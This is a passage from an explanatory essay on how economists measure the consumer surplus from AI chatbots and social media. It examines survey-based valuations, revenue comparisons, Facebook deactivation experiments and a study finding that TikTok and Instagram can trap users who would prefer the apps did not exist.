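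It is harder to tell how much users gain from AI at work. Almost half of the respondents used AI for their jobs, and this was associated with a median value about $9 higher. An accountant who saves an hour by using a chatbot gains if she goes home early. If her employer fills that hour with more work, the employer gains, but she might still refuse to give up the chatbot because she couldn't keep up without it. Some employers also pay for the subscription, so their workers would save nothing by giving it up.

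### Do users gain more than the companies?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare users' gains with $14.2 billion, which they describe as worldwide consumer revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in 2025. But that figure is a forecast by Gartner (2025), a market research firm, of all spending on generative AI models, including spending by businesses. Gartner gave no separate figure for consumers.

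The comparison is also out of date. Gartner (2026) put spending on these models at about $13.0 billion in 2025 and forecast $28.3 billion for 2026. The forecast must leave out much of what AI companies sell, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Not all of that revenue should be compared with the $183 billion, however, because much of it comes from businesses and from other countries, while the survey measures only what individual Americans gain. A business that pays for Claude presumably gains something too, but the $183 billion isn't meant to include that. stevenc81 makes this mistake in reverse, by comparing a reduced estimate of what consumers gain with revenue that comes mostly from businesses.

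A fairer comparison uses consumer spending alone. stevenc81 puts spending on AI subscriptions at roughly $12 billion in 2025, about a tenth of that year's $116 billion in consumer surplus. Even if the surplus were only $25 billion, users would have gained about twice what they paid. The claim that owners gain more than users also concerns profit, which is smaller than revenue, and OpenAI does not yet make a profit. The claim therefore looks false for chatbots at present, unless one counts the rise in the value of the companies' shares. That rise reflects profits investors expect later, so comparing it with one year of users' gains would also be unfair.

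Economists consider it normal for users to get most of the gains from a new product. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators kept only about 3% of the total gains from technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. Rivals copy a new product or find another way to make it, and the price falls, which passes the benefit to buyers. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an op-ed in which Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave Americans $97 billion in consumer surplus in 2024 and brought four AI companies about $7 billion in American revenue. On those figures, the companies' share was about 7%.

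Nordhaus's 3% is an average over many industries, most of which had competing firms. A company that can keep rivals out, as a court found Google had done in search, could capture a larger share. Even a small share doesn't prove that a company isn't extracting value from its users, because all of it could be rent.

Older digital products appear to be worth even more than chatbots. Collis puts the value of ten digital goods to Americans at $1.29 trillion a year, again based on how much money people would accept to give them up.

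### What people cannot put a price on

People can only subtract harms they know about. Most of the chatbot users whose conversation titles reached advertising companies didn't know this was happening, so they couldn't have allowed for it in their answers. Neither could drivers who didn't know that their cars were sending data to insurers.

When users say how much a product is worth to them, they may leave out harm to others, such as what their data reveals about their friends or the higher electricity bills of people who live near a data center.

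Suppose the least a user would accept to give up a chatbot is $30 a month. The survey would record a consumer surplus of $30. If the chatbot also exposes her to $4 worth of risk she doesn't know about, she really gains $26, and if her use costs other people $6, the net gain to everyone except the company is $20. She is much better off than with no chatbot, but $4 worse off than with one that gave the same answers without the hidden risk.

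A large consumer surplus therefore rebuts only the claim that users would be better off without these products at all. Critics can accept that users gain overall and still want Amazon's search results without the worst ads, or a television that doesn't track what people watch.

### A month without Facebook

Asking people to predict life without a product is also less reliable than having them try it. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users and asked how much they would want to be paid to close their accounts for four weeks. This survey involved real money, unlike the AI survey. The median was $100 and the mean was $180, which implied about $31 billion of consumer surplus in the United States for those four weeks.

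The researchers then randomly assigned the 61% of users who wanted less than $102 either to be paid to leave Facebook for the four weeks or to keep using it. Those who left gained about an hour a day on average, and spent some of that time watching television alone and some of it with friends and family. They followed the news less closely and held less polarized political views.

They also reported being slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the median to about the 54th percentile. After the experiment, they used Facebook's phone app about 22% less than the others did, and they wanted less money than before to give it up again. This suggests that some had overestimated how much they would miss it.

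Allcott has since repeated the experiment with many more people. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) report two trials from the weeks before the 2020 election, with nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users, according to Northeastern University. In each trial, one group left the app for six weeks and a comparison group left for only the first week. Emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook effect seemed to come mainly from people over 35, and the Instagram one from women under 25.

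These trials make it more likely that the effect is real but small. They don't show that the original $100 was a mistake. People use Facebook to hear about events, sell furniture and keep up with distant relatives, and they may reasonably want payment for losing that even if they would feel a little better without it. The first experiment also left out everyone who wanted $102 or more, which probably included the people who would lose the most by leaving. All the results are from 2018 and 2020, before the apps filled with short videos chosen by an algorithm.

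### Paying to stay on an app one wishes did not exist

Someone who quits Facebook on her own still lives among people who use it. The payment she would require to quit therefore measures both what she enjoys about the app and what she would suffer from being left out, which could not happen if the app did not exist.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They surveyed American college students about TikTok in July 2023 and about Instagram in August and September 2023. Their main analysis covers 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, whom they asked to consider four weeks without the app in three situations.

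First, each student said how much they would need to be paid to leave while everyone else stayed. Then they answered the same question, assuming the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at their university to leave for pay. Finally, they chose between keeping things as they were and having all participating students, including themselves, leave. In this step, they could ask for money or offer to pay. The researchers would pay the other students whatever they required, so nobody had to worry about forcing a loss on classmates.

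The students had a reason to answer honestly. A computer would generate an offer, and a student chosen for the study would receive it if it was higher than their stated minimum. Students could miss a deal they would have liked if they set the minimum too high, or get one they regretted if they set it too low.

| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
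| Payment wanted if other participants had also been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| What they would pay for all participants to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for this | 60% | 46% |

By the usual measure, the average TikTok user gains $55 from the app. By the last measure, the same user loses $24 because it exists. Bursztyn and colleagues explain how both can be true by setting a person's well-being at zero in a world without the app:

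> gain from using the app = well-being with it − well-being as the only one left out
>
> $55 = −$24 − (−$79)

Once her friends are on TikTok, a student who stays away is $79 worse off than if nobody had it. Joining is worth $55 to her, so it is a sensible decision, but it still leaves her $24 worse off than if nobody had the app. If TikTok charged $30 for the four weeks, she would pay, and a company looking at its sales would think she was satisfied, even though she would be $54 worse off than if the app had never existed.

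This differs from ordinary lock-in, because the student may have no data to lose and no better app to join. The owner can also increase demand in an unusual way, by making life worse for people who stay away. *Product market traps in social media*, a June 2026 policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, points out that TikTok hides comments from people without accounts and that X doesn't show them full threads. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) describes a theoretical paper which similarly concludes that a platform can attract more users while making them worse off, by intensifying the "rat race" for likes and followers. Neither work shows that a company chose a feature for this reason.

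To check whether the students just disliked technology companies or liked the idea of everyone putting their phones away, the researchers put the same questions to users of map apps, which give people little reason to feel left out. On average, those students still wanted to be paid if everyone was to lose their maps. Among Instagram users who wished the app didn't exist, 76% mentioned the fear of missing out when explaining why they stayed, compared with 40% for TikTok.

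The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. The average student would pay only $6 to be rid of Instagram, and fewer than half would pay anything. But in answer to a simpler question, 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 33% of TikTok users. One possible reason for the reversal is that the offer covered four weeks on one campus, while the other question concerned the whole world permanently. Still, if 60% of TikTok users would pay to be rid of it for a month and only a third would prefer a world without it, some of them may not have fully understood one of the questions or thought hard about it.

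The students were also not typical of all users, or even of all students. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users whom the researchers approached agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. Even among the Instagram users who refused, 39% preferred a world without the app, though this was a lower share than among participants. Most participants were women, and they answered during the summer break, when they saw less of their friends in person.

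Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on older adults. In June 2026 the researchers were still calling for studies of the wider population, and their brief relies on the 2023 data. Some of them have founded Nomo, a company that arranges for groups to spend time away from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in the problem. Their older figures of $59 and $28 for TikTok, from an early draft, still circulate.

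Large estimates of consumer surplus cannot settle whether social networks harm their users. An estimate that adds up the payment each person would want for quitting while others stay counts the fear of being left out as a benefit.

Chatbots could have the same problem, because the AI survey asked people to imagine giving up the tools while everyone else kept them. A job applicant may refuse $50 to write cover letters without AI because other applicants use it, though they might all have the same chances if nobody did. The survey would record at least $50 of value for each of them. But 83% of the respondents used AI to look things up, which is closer to using a map than to keeping up with friends on Instagram. To find out how much of the $183 billion comes from keeping up with other people, researchers would have to ask chatbot users what they would pay, or want to be paid, for everyone to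 lose access, which nobody seems to have done yet.
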